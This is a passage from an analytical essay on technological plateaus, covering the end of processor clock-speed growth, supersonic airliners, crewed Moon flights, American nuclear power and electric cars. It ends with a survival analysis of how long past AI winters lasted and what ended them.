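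Dennard and colleagues noticed the flaw in their scaling rule early. They reported in 1974 that a transistor's behaviour below the threshold voltage "does not scale as desired", and thought this a particular concern for memory chips. The rule still worked well enough for three decades.

### Intel's change of course

The industry had also been raising clock speeds faster than the rule allowed. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues collected data on 790 processors for *CPU DB* and found that clocks had sped up much more than transistors had. Designers did this by splitting each instruction into more, shorter stages, as on an assembly line. Intel's 80386 of 1985 had two stages, and the Pentium 4 of 2004 had more than thirty. Without such changes, processors in 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz.

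Shorter pipeline stages use a lot of energy. Built with the same manufacturing technology, a Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as Intel's earlier 486 but would use 23 times the power. Voltages had also fallen more slowly than Dennard's rule required. Between 1985 and 2005, power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold, although under the rule it should not have risen.

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the next version of the Pentium 4, and brought forward its chips with two processors on one piece of silicon (Burt, 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). Intel's president, Paul Otellini, said the company would otherwise have hit a "power wall". "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W," he said (CRN, *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*). Later that year Intel also gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4.

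Intel had plenty of customers. In September 2004, Otellini told developers that worldwide microprocessor sales were heading for a record (*Keynote Transcript*, 2004).

These are the highest advertised clock speeds of some of Intel's fastest processors:

| Year | Processor | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 486 | 33 MHz |
| 1995 | Pentium Pro | 200 MHz |
| 2000 | Pentium 4 | 1,500 MHz |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3,800 MHz |
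| 2014 | Core i7-4790K | 4,400 MHz |
| 2024 | Core i9-14900KS | 6,200 MHz |

Clock speeds grew by about 40% a year from 1990 to 2004 and by about 2.5% a year over the next twenty years. At the earlier rate, they would have passed 3,000 GHz by 2024. Even the later rate is inflated, because the two most recent clock speeds are for short bursts. The guaranteed speed of the 2024 chip's main cores is 3.2 GHz, lower than the Pentium 4's.

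### How fast a single program runs

Clock speed mattered to users only as a proxy for how fast their programs ran. The traditional measure of that is single-thread performance, or how fast a processor executes one sequence of instructions. Preshing (2012) found in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* that it rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or about 52% a year. From February 2004 to June 2011, a typical machine's score rose from 8.1 to 31.7, or about 20% a year.

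Even with this sharp slowdown, scores nearly quadrupled while clock speeds stayed flat. One of Preshing's machines, from 2006, had an Intel Core 2 Duo running at 1,867 MHz and scored 11.4, while a Pentium 4 running at 3,200 MHz had scored 8.1. The newer chip was 41% faster despite a 42% lower clock speed because it did more work per clock cycle and had twice as much fast memory on the chip.

Some of the later improvement in test scores came from software. Danowitz and colleagues note that scores on one part of the standard test rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware, because the programs that translate code for the processor got better at optimising it. The hardware gains eventually shrank as well. In 2018 the computer scientist David Patterson said that microprocessor performance had improved by only 3% in the previous year.

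### Several cores on one chip

Moore's law still gave designers twice as many transistors every two years or so. They had been using the extra transistors to make a single processor more elaborate, but doubling a processor's transistors made it only about 50% faster. After 2004 they used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip.

The power formula shows why this helped. Suppose a designer replaces one core with two identical ones and runs both at 80% of the original voltage and frequency. Each uses 0.8² × 0.8, or 51%, of the original power, so together they use about as much power as the single core did. If the work divides evenly, the two cores do 60% more work in the same time.

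Some researchers had argued for putting several cores on a chip since the mid-1990s, but the National Research Council says their work got little attention while single processors were still improving by more than 50% a year. The replacement was therefore available before the old method failed, and Intel was selling dual-core chips within about a year of cancelling Tejas.

How much a program gained from extra cores depended on how much of its work could be divided. Sixteen cores can shrink a thousand photographs almost sixteen times as fast as one core, because each can take a share. A spreadsheet that calculates each row from the row above runs no faster, because only one core can work at a time. Most programs are somewhere in between. Amdahl's law describes this limit, which also held back Japan's parallel machines. Under the law, a program that must do a tenth of its work in sequence runs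 only 6.4 times as fast on sixteen cores as on one, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

Video encoding, scientific simulation and web servers with many visitors gained a lot from extra cores, but interactive software often gained less. Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* gives the example of a single-threaded browser tab, so extra cores won't make the page load instantly. Programmers also had to rewrite software to use the cores, whereas faster clocks had sped up old programs without changes.

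### Graphics processors and specialised chips

Graphics processors took the same approach further, with hundreds or thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different data. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry of the result can be calculated separately. Neural networks therefore benefited greatly from these processors, as the 2012 ImageNet result showed.

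The graphics card used for that result, Nvidia's GTX 580, could do about 1.6 trillion operations a second, with its arithmetic units running at about 1.5 GHz. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can do nearly 1,000 trillion a second at under 2 GHz. The H100 does roughly 600 times as many operations a second while using about three times the power. Part of the gain comes from using less precise numbers, which neural networks tolerate well.

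Chips designed for one kind of calculation can save even more energy. The National Research Council compared chips made with similar manufacturing technology and found that specialised ones were roughly 1,000 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors. It also cited an estimate that a climate supercomputer built from custom chips would need 2.5 megawatts, compared with 179 for one built from standard processors. But each custom chip cost $20 million to $50 million to design, which only a large market could repay. Neural networks later provided such a market. Google began using its own AI chips in 2015, and several other companies followed.

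In 2011, the council expected power to limit the growth of all computing systems within a decade, including parallel ones, and described 130 watts as the physical limit for cooling a chip with air. Power did become a major constraint, but Nvidia has since sold air-cooled servers whose H100 chips use up to 700 watts each. Customers were willing to pay for bulky heat sinks, powerful fans and far more electricity when the computing was valuable enough.

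### A lasting plateau or a short one

On one reading, processors reached a lasting plateau in 2004. Dennard's rule stopped working, nobody found a way to restore it, and two decades later clock speeds had not returned to anything like their old growth. On the other reading, the interruption was brief, because total computing power kept growing by another route. The growth rates below support both, depending on the row:

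| Measure | Growth per year before the change | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 40% (1990–2004) | 2.5% (2004–2024) |
| Single-thread performance | 52% (1996–2004) | 20% (2004–2011), later much less |
| World's fastest supercomputer | 86% (1993–2004) | 66% (2004–2024) |

The last row comes from the Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard problem. The fastest machine did about 60 billion operations a second in June 1993, 71 trillion in November 2004 and 1.7 quintillion in November 2024. Supercomputers already relied on many processors before 2004, so they were less affected when clock speeds stopped rising. The top machine went from 140 cores in the 1990s to 10.6 million in Sunway TaihuLight, the leader from 2016 (Hatfield, 2019, *Supercomputer trend data*).

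Total computing power can overstate technical progress, because buying more chips also increases it. The leading supercomputer of 2024 used roughly 85 times as much electricity as the leader of November 2004. Speed per watt still improved about 300-fold, or 33% a year, so most of the growth came from technical progress, but that progress was slower than the totals suggest.

Clock speed has the opposite fault, because it makes the slowdown look almost total. Otellini called megahertz a "surrogate measure" of performance, but it worked as one only until designers switched from faster clocks to other ways of making programs run faster.

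The slowdown has never ended for programs that are hard to split across processors, such as an accountant's spreadsheet. AI programs split well, and the computing power available to their developers kept growing. Both facts were hard to see in 2004. Someone who predicted then that no desktop processor would reach 10 GHz within twenty years would have been right, but would have been wrong to conclude that computers would stay too slow to train large neural networks.

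## Supersonic airliners, crewed Moon flights, nuclear power and electric cars

When clock speeds stopped rising, chip designers found other ways to make computers faster, but some technologies have gone backwards. No airline has carried passengers faster than sound since 2003, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. American utilities ordered a record 41 nuclear reactors in 1973, but after 1978 they ordered none for almost thirty years. Electric cars disappeared for most of a century.

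### Supersonic passenger flight

Concorde, which British and French companies built together, entered service in January 1976. It cruised at twice the speed of sound and took about 100 passengers from London to New York in three and a half hours, half the time of an ordinary jet. In 1962 the two governments expected to spend £70 million on developing it, but by 1976 the bill was at least £1.5 billion. The market forecast was 350 aircraft, but the companies built only 20, including prototypes and test aircraft. Fourteen entered airline service, seven each with British Airways and Air France.

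The main problem was fuel. In level flight the engines have to overcome drag, D, which equals the aircraft's weight W divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. The energy needed to fly a distance d is therefore

$$E = D\,d = \frac{W}{L/D}\,d$$

An aircraft flying faster than sound loses energy to shock waves, which sharply lowers its lift-to-drag ratio. The ratio was about 7 for Concorde at Mach 2 and about 17 for a Boeing 747, so each tonne of Concorde needed 2.4 times as much energy per kilometre as a tonne of 747. Concorde also weighed about 1.85 tonnes per seat at take-off, compared with about 0.95 for a 747-400. Together, these differences would make Concorde use nearly five times as much energy per seat. The actual gap was slightly larger. Concorde used about 17 litres of fuel per seat for every 100 km, and the 747 used about 3.

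British planners knew in the 1950s that drag would make supersonic aircraft burn more fuel. They argued that airlines would need fewer aircraft because each could make more trips, and that the savings would cover the extra fuel as long as fuel remained a small part of the cost. Then the price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, two years before Concorde carried its first passengers.

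In 1997 a return flight on Concorde between New York and London cost $7,995, more than thirty times the cheapest fare on the route. Concorde saved about seven hours over the round trip, so passengers who chose it over the cheapest fare paid about $1,100 extra for each hour saved.

Noise was the other problem. A supersonic aircraft creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a bang, called a sonic boom. In 1964 the American government flew military jets over Oklahoma City to make about eight sonic booms a day for six months, and 27% of residents said they could not learn to live with them. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited surveys of public opinion when it banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. Other countries had similar rules, so Concorde could fly at full speed only over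 the sea.

A Concorde crashed outside Paris in 2000, killing 113 people, and demand for transatlantic flights fell after the attacks of September 2001. Concorde carried its last passengers in October 2003.

Companies are now trying to revive supersonic flight. In January 2025 the American start-up Boom flew its small XB-1 test aircraft faster than sound. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) calls it the first independently developed jet to do so. The XB-1 also used an effect called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the boom upwards, so the boom from a high aircraft flying only slightly faster than sound never reaches the ground. NASA's X-59, whose long nose is meant to soften the boom to a thump, first flew in October 2025. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with noise limits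 (Revell, *'Lightning speed'*, 2026).

Removing the ban on supersonic flight over land would enlarge the market, letting manufacturers spread development costs over more aircraft. But the ban never applied to the Atlantic, and no airline replaced Concorde there with another supersonic airliner. Cost was probably the bigger obstacle, and the new rules don't reduce drag, which increases fuel use. Boom hopes to have its planned airliner in service around 2029. It would fly at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde did in 1976.

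In the meantime, airlines made travel cheaper, which was the improvement most passengers would pay for. The number of people flying each year has grown roughly tenfold since the mid-1970s.

### Crewed flights to the Moon

The United States landed astronauts on the Moon six times between July 1969 and December 1972. *Lessons from the Past* (Logsdon, 2014) describes how the flights ended. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at nearly 4.4% in 1966. Its share of discretionary non-defence spending, the part of the civilian budget that Congress approves every year, fell from 19% that year to just over 8% when Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, and to about 6% by mid-1973.

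The Planetary Society's *NASA Budget* puts NASA's share of federal spending at 0.36% in 2026, about a twelfth of its peak. The drop in share exaggerates the cut because the federal budget has grown. After inflation, NASA still gets roughly 40% of what it received in 1966.

Two weeks after the first Moon landing, NASA proposed an expedition to Mars that would leave on 12 November 1981. Nixon rejected it. By December 1969 he was telling colleagues that he "did not see the need to go to the moon six more times". NASA cancelled one landing in January 1970 and two more that September. Scientific American's *Down to Earth* names tighter budgets as a major factor in the cancellations. Nixon then spent much of 1971 trying to cancel Apollo 16 and 17, until advisers talked him out of it (Logsdon, 2014, *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration*).

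According to Logsdon, Nixon saw little to gain from further landings because the United States had already won its race with the Soviet Union. Public enthusiasm had never been the reason for going to the Moon. Smithsonian Magazine's *Ten Enduring Myths About the U.S. Space Program* reports that throughout the 1960s between 45% and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space, and that only 53% thought the first landing had been worth the cost. John F. Kennedy had ignored similar polls because he wanted to beat the Soviet Union, but Nixon cited them as a reason for cuts.

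NASA's share of the federal budget began to fall three years before anyone reached the Moon, while Lyndon Johnson was refusing to approve any programme to follow Apollo. Reaching the Moon then removed the best argument for reversing the decline.

The equipment still worked when crewed Moon flights stopped, so at first only funding had stalled, but capability soon stalled too. NASA suspended production of the Saturn V rocket, the unused rockets went to museums, and the engineers who knew how to build them moved on. When the United States decided to return, it had to develop a new rocket and capsule. Their first joint flight, planned for 2016, took place in November 2022 without a crew.

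Artemis, the present programme, is also much cheaper than Apollo. NASA had spent about $105 billion on Artemis and its rocket and capsule by the first attempt to launch a crew, compared with $309 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *Apollo vs. Artemis Spending*. In April 2026 Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and back without landing, the first people to travel there since 1972 (Cutmore, 2026, *Artemis II in pictures*). The next mission, planned for 2027, will stay in low Earth orbit to test operations with a lander (NASA, 2026). In 2019 the target for landing people was 2024. NASA now hopes to do so in 2028, but in October it had not yet chosen between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

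If NASA keeps to its schedule, the gap between crewed Moon landings will be about 55 years. Competition with China, which plans to land astronauts there by 2030, has helped revive the programme.

### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered about 250 reactors from the 1950s onwards and cancelled nearly half of them. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s similar plants routinely took 150 to 200. Adjusted for inflation, American construction costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000, while French costs rose much less.

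Those figures are "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest to pay. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) reports them for 349 reactors in seven countries. It shows that costs rose far more slowly in most other countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea, and concludes that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

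Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delay. They also accused Lovering and colleagues of selecting data and ignoring problems with the French figures. The objection about interest is easy to check. If a builder spends an overnight cost C evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate r, the total by completion is

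$$C \times \frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

With an overnight cost of $5,000 per kilowatt and 8% interest, this gives:

| Construction time | Cost per kilowatt with interest |
|---|---|
| 5 years | $6,150 |
| 10 years | $7,660 |
| 15 years | $9,670 |

Overnight costs therefore understate how much the slow American projects cost their owners. But including interest would widen the contrast with countries that built quickly, so it wouldn't support the idea that reactors become expensive everywhere. Weak data is a more serious problem for Lovering and colleagues, because the South Korean costs that best support their case come largely from the industry and have had little independent checking.

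People who blame regulation point to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Regulators then demanded changes to reactors already half built. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* attributes the sharp rise in American nuclear costs to the delays that followed. The institute campaigns for nuclear power and employed two of the cost study's three authors, but the timing supports its explanation for the reactors under construction in 1979.

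Reactor orders had collapsed before the accident, so it can't have been the cause. Utilities had planned for electricity use to grow by about 7% a year, which would have nearly doubled it between 1973 and 1983. After the oil crisis it grew by only about 2.3% a year, so consumption in 1983 was about a quarter higher than in 1973, and many of the reactors on order had no customers for their electricity.

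Project management explains more of the difference between countries. France gave the job to one state utility, which built more than fifty reactors to a few standard designs, and South Korea also repeated its designs. In the United States, dozens of utilities ordered reactors, often to different plans, and builders frequently started before the plans were complete. More than half of the increase in American costs between 1976 and 1987 came from things other than standard reactor equipment, such as supervising the workers. But regulation and management are hard to separate, because a new safety rule costs far more if workers must rip out pipes at ten different plants than if engineers can change one drawing for ten identical plants they haven't started building.

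Long pauses in construction seem to make reactors even slower and more expensive to build. Two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. France had stopped ordering reactors once it was getting about three quarters of its electricity from them. The reactor it began at Flamanville in 2007 took seventeen years instead of the planned five. China, which kept building, usually needed five to seven years per reactor.

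Construction of American reactors stalled, but existing reactors improved. Operators ran them about 56% of the time in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and as plants begun in the 1970s opened, nuclear output roughly tripled between 1980 and 2000.

Demand for electricity is growing again in the United States, partly because of AI. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island if its owner restarted it, and Google and Amazon signed agreements with companies developing small reactors. In 2025 the American government set a target of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. The nuclear revival consists mainly of restarts and plans. These are good evidence that demand has returned, but not that Americans can build reactors more cheaply.

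### Electric cars

In 1900 American factories made 4,192 cars. Of these, 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and 936 on petrol, so electric cars had 38% of the market. They were quiet and easy to start, while the driver of a petrol car had to turn a heavy crank by hand. By the mid-1930s electric cars had almost vanished.

The battery was the electric car's main technical weakness. A lead-acid battery of the time stored around 20 watt-hours per kilogram. A car carrying 400 kg of these batteries would store 8 kilowatt-hours, enough for 50 km if it used 0.16 kilowatt-hours per kilometre. A tank with 40 kg of petrol contains about 480 kilowatt-hours. Even an engine that wastes 85% of that energy delivers 72 kilowatt-hours, nine times as much as the batteries from a tenth of the weight.

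The short range of early electric cars became a bigger problem as roads improved and more people drove between towns. Many country homes also had no electricity for charging. Meanwhile, petrol cars became cheaper and easier to use. In 1912 a Ford Model T cost about $650 and an electric roadster about $1,750. That same year, Cadillac introduced an electric starter that replaced the hand crank. Electric vehicles remained in use for a few jobs where short range didn't matter, such as delivering milk in Britain.

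Governments tried to bring electric cars back before the batteries were ready. In 1990 California required that 2% of the cars the biggest carmakers sold there have no exhaust emissions by 1998, rising to 10% by 2003. General Motors built about 1,100 electric EV1s, leased them to drivers, and later took them back and crushed most of them. The carmakers fought the rule, and California repeatedly weakened it.

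The better battery came from consumer electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, for video cameras. Sales of phones and laptops then funded years of improvement, and Tesla's first car, in 2008, used 6,831 small cells of the type found in laptops. A modern battery pack stores around 160 watt-hours per kilogram, so the 400 kg of batteries in the earlier example would now hold 64 kilowatt-hours and take the car 400 km. The research firm BloombergNEF found that the average price of a pack fell from well over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. At the 2025 price, 64 kilowatt-hours cost about $6,900, compared with more than $64,000 in 2010.

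Policy mattered too, but mainly once the batteries were good enough. China subsidised buyers from 2009, the United States offered tax credits, the European Union limited the average emissions of new cars, and Norway exempted electric cars from heavy taxes. These measures created sales while the cars were still too expensive, and battery makers cut their costs as they produced more. In 2025 about a quarter of new cars worldwide were electric, including plug-in hybrids. In Norway, fully electric cars alone made up about 96% of new cars.

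The length of the gap depends on whether it is measured by annual sales or market share. Americans bought more plug-in cars in 2011 than American factories had made in any year of the first era, so annual sales recovered after about a century. But electric cars still have only around a tenth of the American market, far below their share in 1900.

### Whether the same causes could hold back AI

Physics could stop a particular way of improving AI, as it stopped the rise in clock speeds, but it is less likely to stop AI altogether. Every supersonic aircraft has to push through the same air, whereas the high cost of scaling AI comes from current models and training methods, and a different method might avoid it. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thinking need not use much power. This doesn't show how to build such a system, but there is no similar evidence that a supersonic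 airliner could run on little energy.

A mismatch between cost and demand is a more plausible cause of a scaling stall. If a new model cost five times as much to train and customers hardly noticed the difference, developers would have the same reason to stop that airlines had for not replacing Concorde. The stall might be shorter, though, because computing gets cheaper over time, while the air resistance that makes supersonic flight expensive doesn't change. If the cost of a calculation fell by 30% a year, a training run that was five times too expensive would become affordable in about four and a half years. Demand for AI is also broader. Concorde offered only speed, to people who could already cross the Atlantic in comfort, whereas a better model might be useful in almost any office job.

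Public opposition has usually held back a technology only in the countries where people objected to it. Americans who disliked nuclear power could delay reactors in the United States, but China and South Korea went on building them. The ban on sonic booms was more effective because an aircraft has to fly over the people it disturbs. An AI company that can't build a data centre in one place can often build it elsewhere and serve the same customers. Opposition could therefore produce a lasting plateau only if it led to restrictions in every country able to train leading models. That might be easier than it sounds, since few countries have enough advanced chips, but it didn't happen in any of these four cases.

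Deep Blue was a small AI counterpart to the Moon landings. IBM retired it after it beat the world chess champion in 1997, because the company had achieved what it wanted. Chess programs kept improving because other people wanted stronger ones and could write them on ordinary computers. Only the American government paid for crewed Moon flights, and when it lost interest, nobody else could afford to continue them. AI would be in that position only if training became so expensive that one or two governments had to pay for it.

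Nuclear power's history suggests that a stall could outlast its cause. American demand for reactors came back, but the experienced builders had retired. AI developers would also lose some skills in a long funding stall, particularly in running very large training jobs. But they could keep their code, data and trained models, which preserve more of what they know than a finished reactor preserves of how to build another.

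### Cases chosen because they stalled

Examples picked for their outcome can't show how common stalls are. People cite Concorde and Apollo as warnings about AI because both stalled. Somebody else could pick solar panels, which have become more than 99% cheaper since the 1970s, or DNA sequencing, and argue that technology hardly ever stops improving.

The result also depends on how narrowly one defines a technology, because dividing technologies into smaller parts can yield more examples of stalls. Supersonic flight stalled while air travel as a whole grew enormously, and reactor construction stalled in the United States but not in China.

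Systematic studies avoid some of this by choosing their cases before looking at the outcome. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, tracked the performance of 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. They found long periods without any improvement, followed by sudden jumps, rather than the S-shaped curves they expected, in which improvement is slow, then fast, then slow again. In 2012 they and two colleagues extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 yearly observations. A model they called "Step and Wait" predicted performance better than smooth curves such as Moore's law did.

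On this evidence, a few flat years are a poor reason to think a technology has reached its limit. But the sample consists of products that companies kept making and selling. It leaves out most technologies that people gave up on, so it can't show how often a plateau becomes permanent.

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) used a different sample in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* They started with cost records for 66 technologies, many of them chemicals, and dropped 13, a fifth of the sample, because the records showed no statistically significant improvement. That share is only a rough guide to how often technologies fail to improve. It may be too high because some of the records were short, and slow improvement can be hard to detect in a few years of data. But people keep long price records mostly for things that sell, which biases the share downward, since a technology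 like crewed Moon flight would be unlikely to appear in the sample.

Revivals are even harder to count. Research on them relies mostly on single cases, such as Ryan Raffaelli's 2019 study of Swiss mechanical watches. Mechanical watches were nearly wiped out by cheap quartz watches in the 1970s, then returned as luxury goods. Nobody keeps a comparable record of technologies that never returned. The steam car, for example, was the most popular type of American car in 1900, ahead of the electric car, but no large manufacturer makes one today.

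## How long the stalls lasted and what ended them

The stalls described so far lasted from about three years, for American military robot vehicles, to about a century, for electric cars, and several are still going on. The table covers them up to the end of 2026. "Years" is a best estimate of how long the longer of the two stalls, funding or capability, lasted, with a range where sources or measures disagree. A plus sign means the stall hasn't ended.

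| What stopped | Start | End of funding stall | End of capability stall | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation of general text, US | 1962–66 | 1992 or later | About 1990 | 28 (12–30) | Successor method: statistical translation |
| Neural networks, first time | About 1966 | Mid-1980s | 1986 | 20 | Old method with a new training rule |
| Neural networks, second time | Late 1990s | About 2012 | 2012 | 14 (13–17) | Old method with faster chips and more data |
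| British AI research | 1973 | 1983 | No clear stall | 10 | Narrower version of the old method |
| DARPA speech research | 1976 | 1984 | No stall | 8 | Successor method: statistical recognition |
| Expert systems | 1987 | Not ended | Not ended | 39+ | Nothing yet |
| AI as a whole (overlaps with expert systems) | 1987 | 1993–2012 | No clear stall | 6–25 | Successor method: neural networks |
| Military robot vehicles, US | 1988 | 1991 | No stall | 3 | New military demand |
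| Japan's logic machines | 1992–95 | Not ended | Not ended | 31+ | Nothing yet |
| Self-driving cars | 2020–22 | 2024 | 2024, if there was one | 4 (2–5) | Old method, rebuilt part by part |
| Processor clock speeds | 2004 | No stall | Not ended | 22+ | Nothing yet, though extra cores raised total computing power |
| Supersonic airliners | 2003 | Not ended | Not ended | 23+ | Nothing yet |
| Crewed Moon landings | 1972 | Not ended | Not ended | 54+ | Nothing yet |
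| American reactor orders | 1978 | Not ended | Not ended | 48+ | Nothing yet |
| Electric cars | About 1912 | Unclear | 2011, by annual sales | 99 (75–99) | Successor battery: lithium-ion |

Stalls in funding alone ended within ten years. Britain resumed funding AI because of Japan's Fifth Generation project, and the Pentagon resumed funding robot vehicles after the Gulf War. Capability stalls mostly lasted longer, with the AI cases that ended lasting 14, 20 and 28 years. The exception is self-driving cars, which arguably never stopped improving. The difference makes sense because a government can restore funding in one budget, while ending a capability stall takes new ideas that it can't produce on demand.

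### Counting stalls that haven't ended

The seven AI stalls that ended lasted a median of 10 years, excluding the stall in AI as a whole because it overlaps with the others. This is a flawed estimate of how long stalls typically last, because it leaves out expert systems and Japan's logic machines, which have been stalled longer than any of the seven. Counting expert systems as a 39-year stall would also be wrong, because 39 years is only a minimum.

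Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study closes. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each case for as long as its outcome is known. If S(t) is the estimated share of stalls that last longer than t years, then each time a stall ends

$$S(t_j) = S(t_{j-1})\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

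Here n is the number of stalls known to have lasted until just before that time, and d is the number that end then. The median is the time at which S falls to one half.

The calculation uses nine AI stalls. One ends after 3 years, so S falls to 8/9, or 89%. One of the remaining eight ends after 4 years, so S falls to 8/9 × 7/8, or 78%. The table continues the calculation and repeats it with the five technologies from outside AI.

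| Years | AI stalls still running | Share lasting longer | All stalls still running | Share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 89% | 14 | 93% |
| 4 | 8 | 78% | 13 | 86% |
| 8 | 7 | 67% | 12 | 79% |
| 10 | 6 | 56% | 11 | 71% |
| 14 | 5 | 44% | 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 4 | 33% | 9 | 57% |
| 28 | 3 | 22% | 6 | 48% |
| 99 | – | – | 1 | 0% |

The number of stalls still counted in the full set drops from nine to six between 20 and 28 years, but only one of those three stalls ended. The other two, in clock speeds and supersonic airliners, are ongoing. They leave the calculation at 22 and 23 years because nobody knows how much longer they will last.

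The median stall lasted 14 years in the AI cases and 28 years across all cases. The 28-year figure is less useful because the non-AI technologies were chosen for having stalled for decades.

Nine cases also leave a lot of uncertainty. If they were independent random draws, each would have an even chance of falling above or below the true median. The chance that no more than one of the nine fell above it would be 10/512, and the same goes for below. There would therefore be a 96% chance that the true median lies between the second-shortest stall (4 years) and the second-longest (at least 31 years).

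Clark and colleagues also require that cases that leave the calculation early be as likely to end later as the cases that remain, and the full set probably doesn't meet this condition. Clock speeds left at 22 years, but they had run into a physical limit, so they are less likely to recover than machine translation was at that point. If anything, this makes the 28-year median too low.

### How much one case matters

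Changing a single case or date can shift these medians a lot. When exactly half of the stalls last longer than a given time, and none of those ends until some later time, any value between the two times is a median, so the table gives a range.

| Change | AI median | Median for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 28 |
| Machine translation stalled from 1966 to 1978 | 12 | 20 to 99 |
| Leave out self-driving cars | 14 to 20 | 99 |
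| Replace expert systems with AI as a whole, ending in 1993 | 10 | 20 to 28 |
| Replace expert systems with AI as a whole, ending in 2012 | 14 | 25 |

All of these changes are defensible. The Texas translation group resumed work in 1978, and Hutchins writes of "ten years of neglect" for the research, though longer for government funding. Self-driving cars might not belong in the list, since they had more of a shake-out than a winter. But removing them moves the median for all cases from 28 years to 99, because just over half of the stalls then remain unfinished until the electric car returns. Some changes, such as treating the Artemis II flight around the Moon as the end of the lunar stall, affect neither median.

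The median length of the AI stalls stays between 10 and 20 years throughout, so "one or two decades" is a fair summary. The median for all cases is too unstable to use.

### Whether progress resumes through a new method

Between two and five of the nine AI stalls ended when somebody replaced the old method, depending on how generously one counts. Machine translation and speech recognition are the two clear cases. Expert systems and Japan's logic machines count only if recovery means that somebody eventually achieved their aims, because neither technique recovered. The first neural network stall is a partial fit, because researchers kept Rosenblatt's weighted sums and added a training rule. In the other four cases, work resumed with the old method or a modified version of it.

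Where another method did take over, it had usually existed for years:

| Stalled method | What took over | Did it exist when the stall began? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based translation, 1960s | Statistical translation | Yes, Warren Weaver suggested it in 1949 |
| Speech recognition with hand-built grammars, 1976 | Statistical recognition | Yes, at Carnegie Mellon and IBM |
| Single-layer networks, about 1966 | Backpropagation | Disputed |
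| Expert systems and logic machines, 1987–95 | Trained models, mainly neural networks | Yes, backpropagation became well known in 1986 |
| Faster clocks, 2004 | Several cores | Yes, researchers had argued for it since the mid-1990s |
| Lead-acid electric cars, about 1912 | Lithium-ion batteries | No |

Statistical translation had already been tried, not just suggested, when funding collapsed. According to Hutchins, a group at the RAND Corporation had used statistics to build translation glossaries. The entry for backpropagation depends on who gets the credit. Seppo Linnainmaa published the calculation in 1970, after the stall began, but *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces it to 1963.

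Hooker attributes such delays to the fact that an idea can win or lose because of how well it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its merits. Neural networks, for example, ran much better on graphics processors than on ordinary processors. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors. Hooker says most of the experimental parallel computers of the 1980s would not have helped, because their designers had built them for logic programming, which was then in fashion.

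This explains the second neural network stall well, but it works less well for the first because that stall ended without special hardware. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

A forecaster might be reassured by the table and assume that the successor to today's methods already exists somewhere. Church and Liberman (2021) come close to this view in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*. They say the dominant approach to processing language changes about every twenty years, and think the next one can always be found in research groups that seem marginal at the time.

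But most marginal groups stay marginal. In the mid-1990s, the candidates to renew AI included robots that reacted directly to their surroundings; genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and select the best of many trial solutions; and artificial life, the simulation of evolving organisms. According to Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM, a 1996 textbook listed artificial life as one of three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and neural networks. Artificial life soon faded as a field, and neural networks became the dominant approach in 2012.

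Experts who expect a change can also be wrong about its direction. In 2011 Church predicted that a new generation would rebel against statistical methods. It did, but Church and Liberman admit that the rebellion "took an unexpected turn". Researchers adopted neural networks instead of going back to logic and grammar.

Even a correct guess about which approach will replace a stalled one is little help in predicting when. About forty years passed between Weaver's suggestion and IBM's translation results, but only about ten between the early arguments for putting several cores on a chip and Intel's switch to that design.

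### Winters that people forgot

People know about AI winters because AI eventually succeeded, and historians writing during a boom describe the earlier slumps as interruptions. If neural networks had failed in 2012, their second stall would still be going on, and few people would call it a winter, because the word implies that a recovery will follow.

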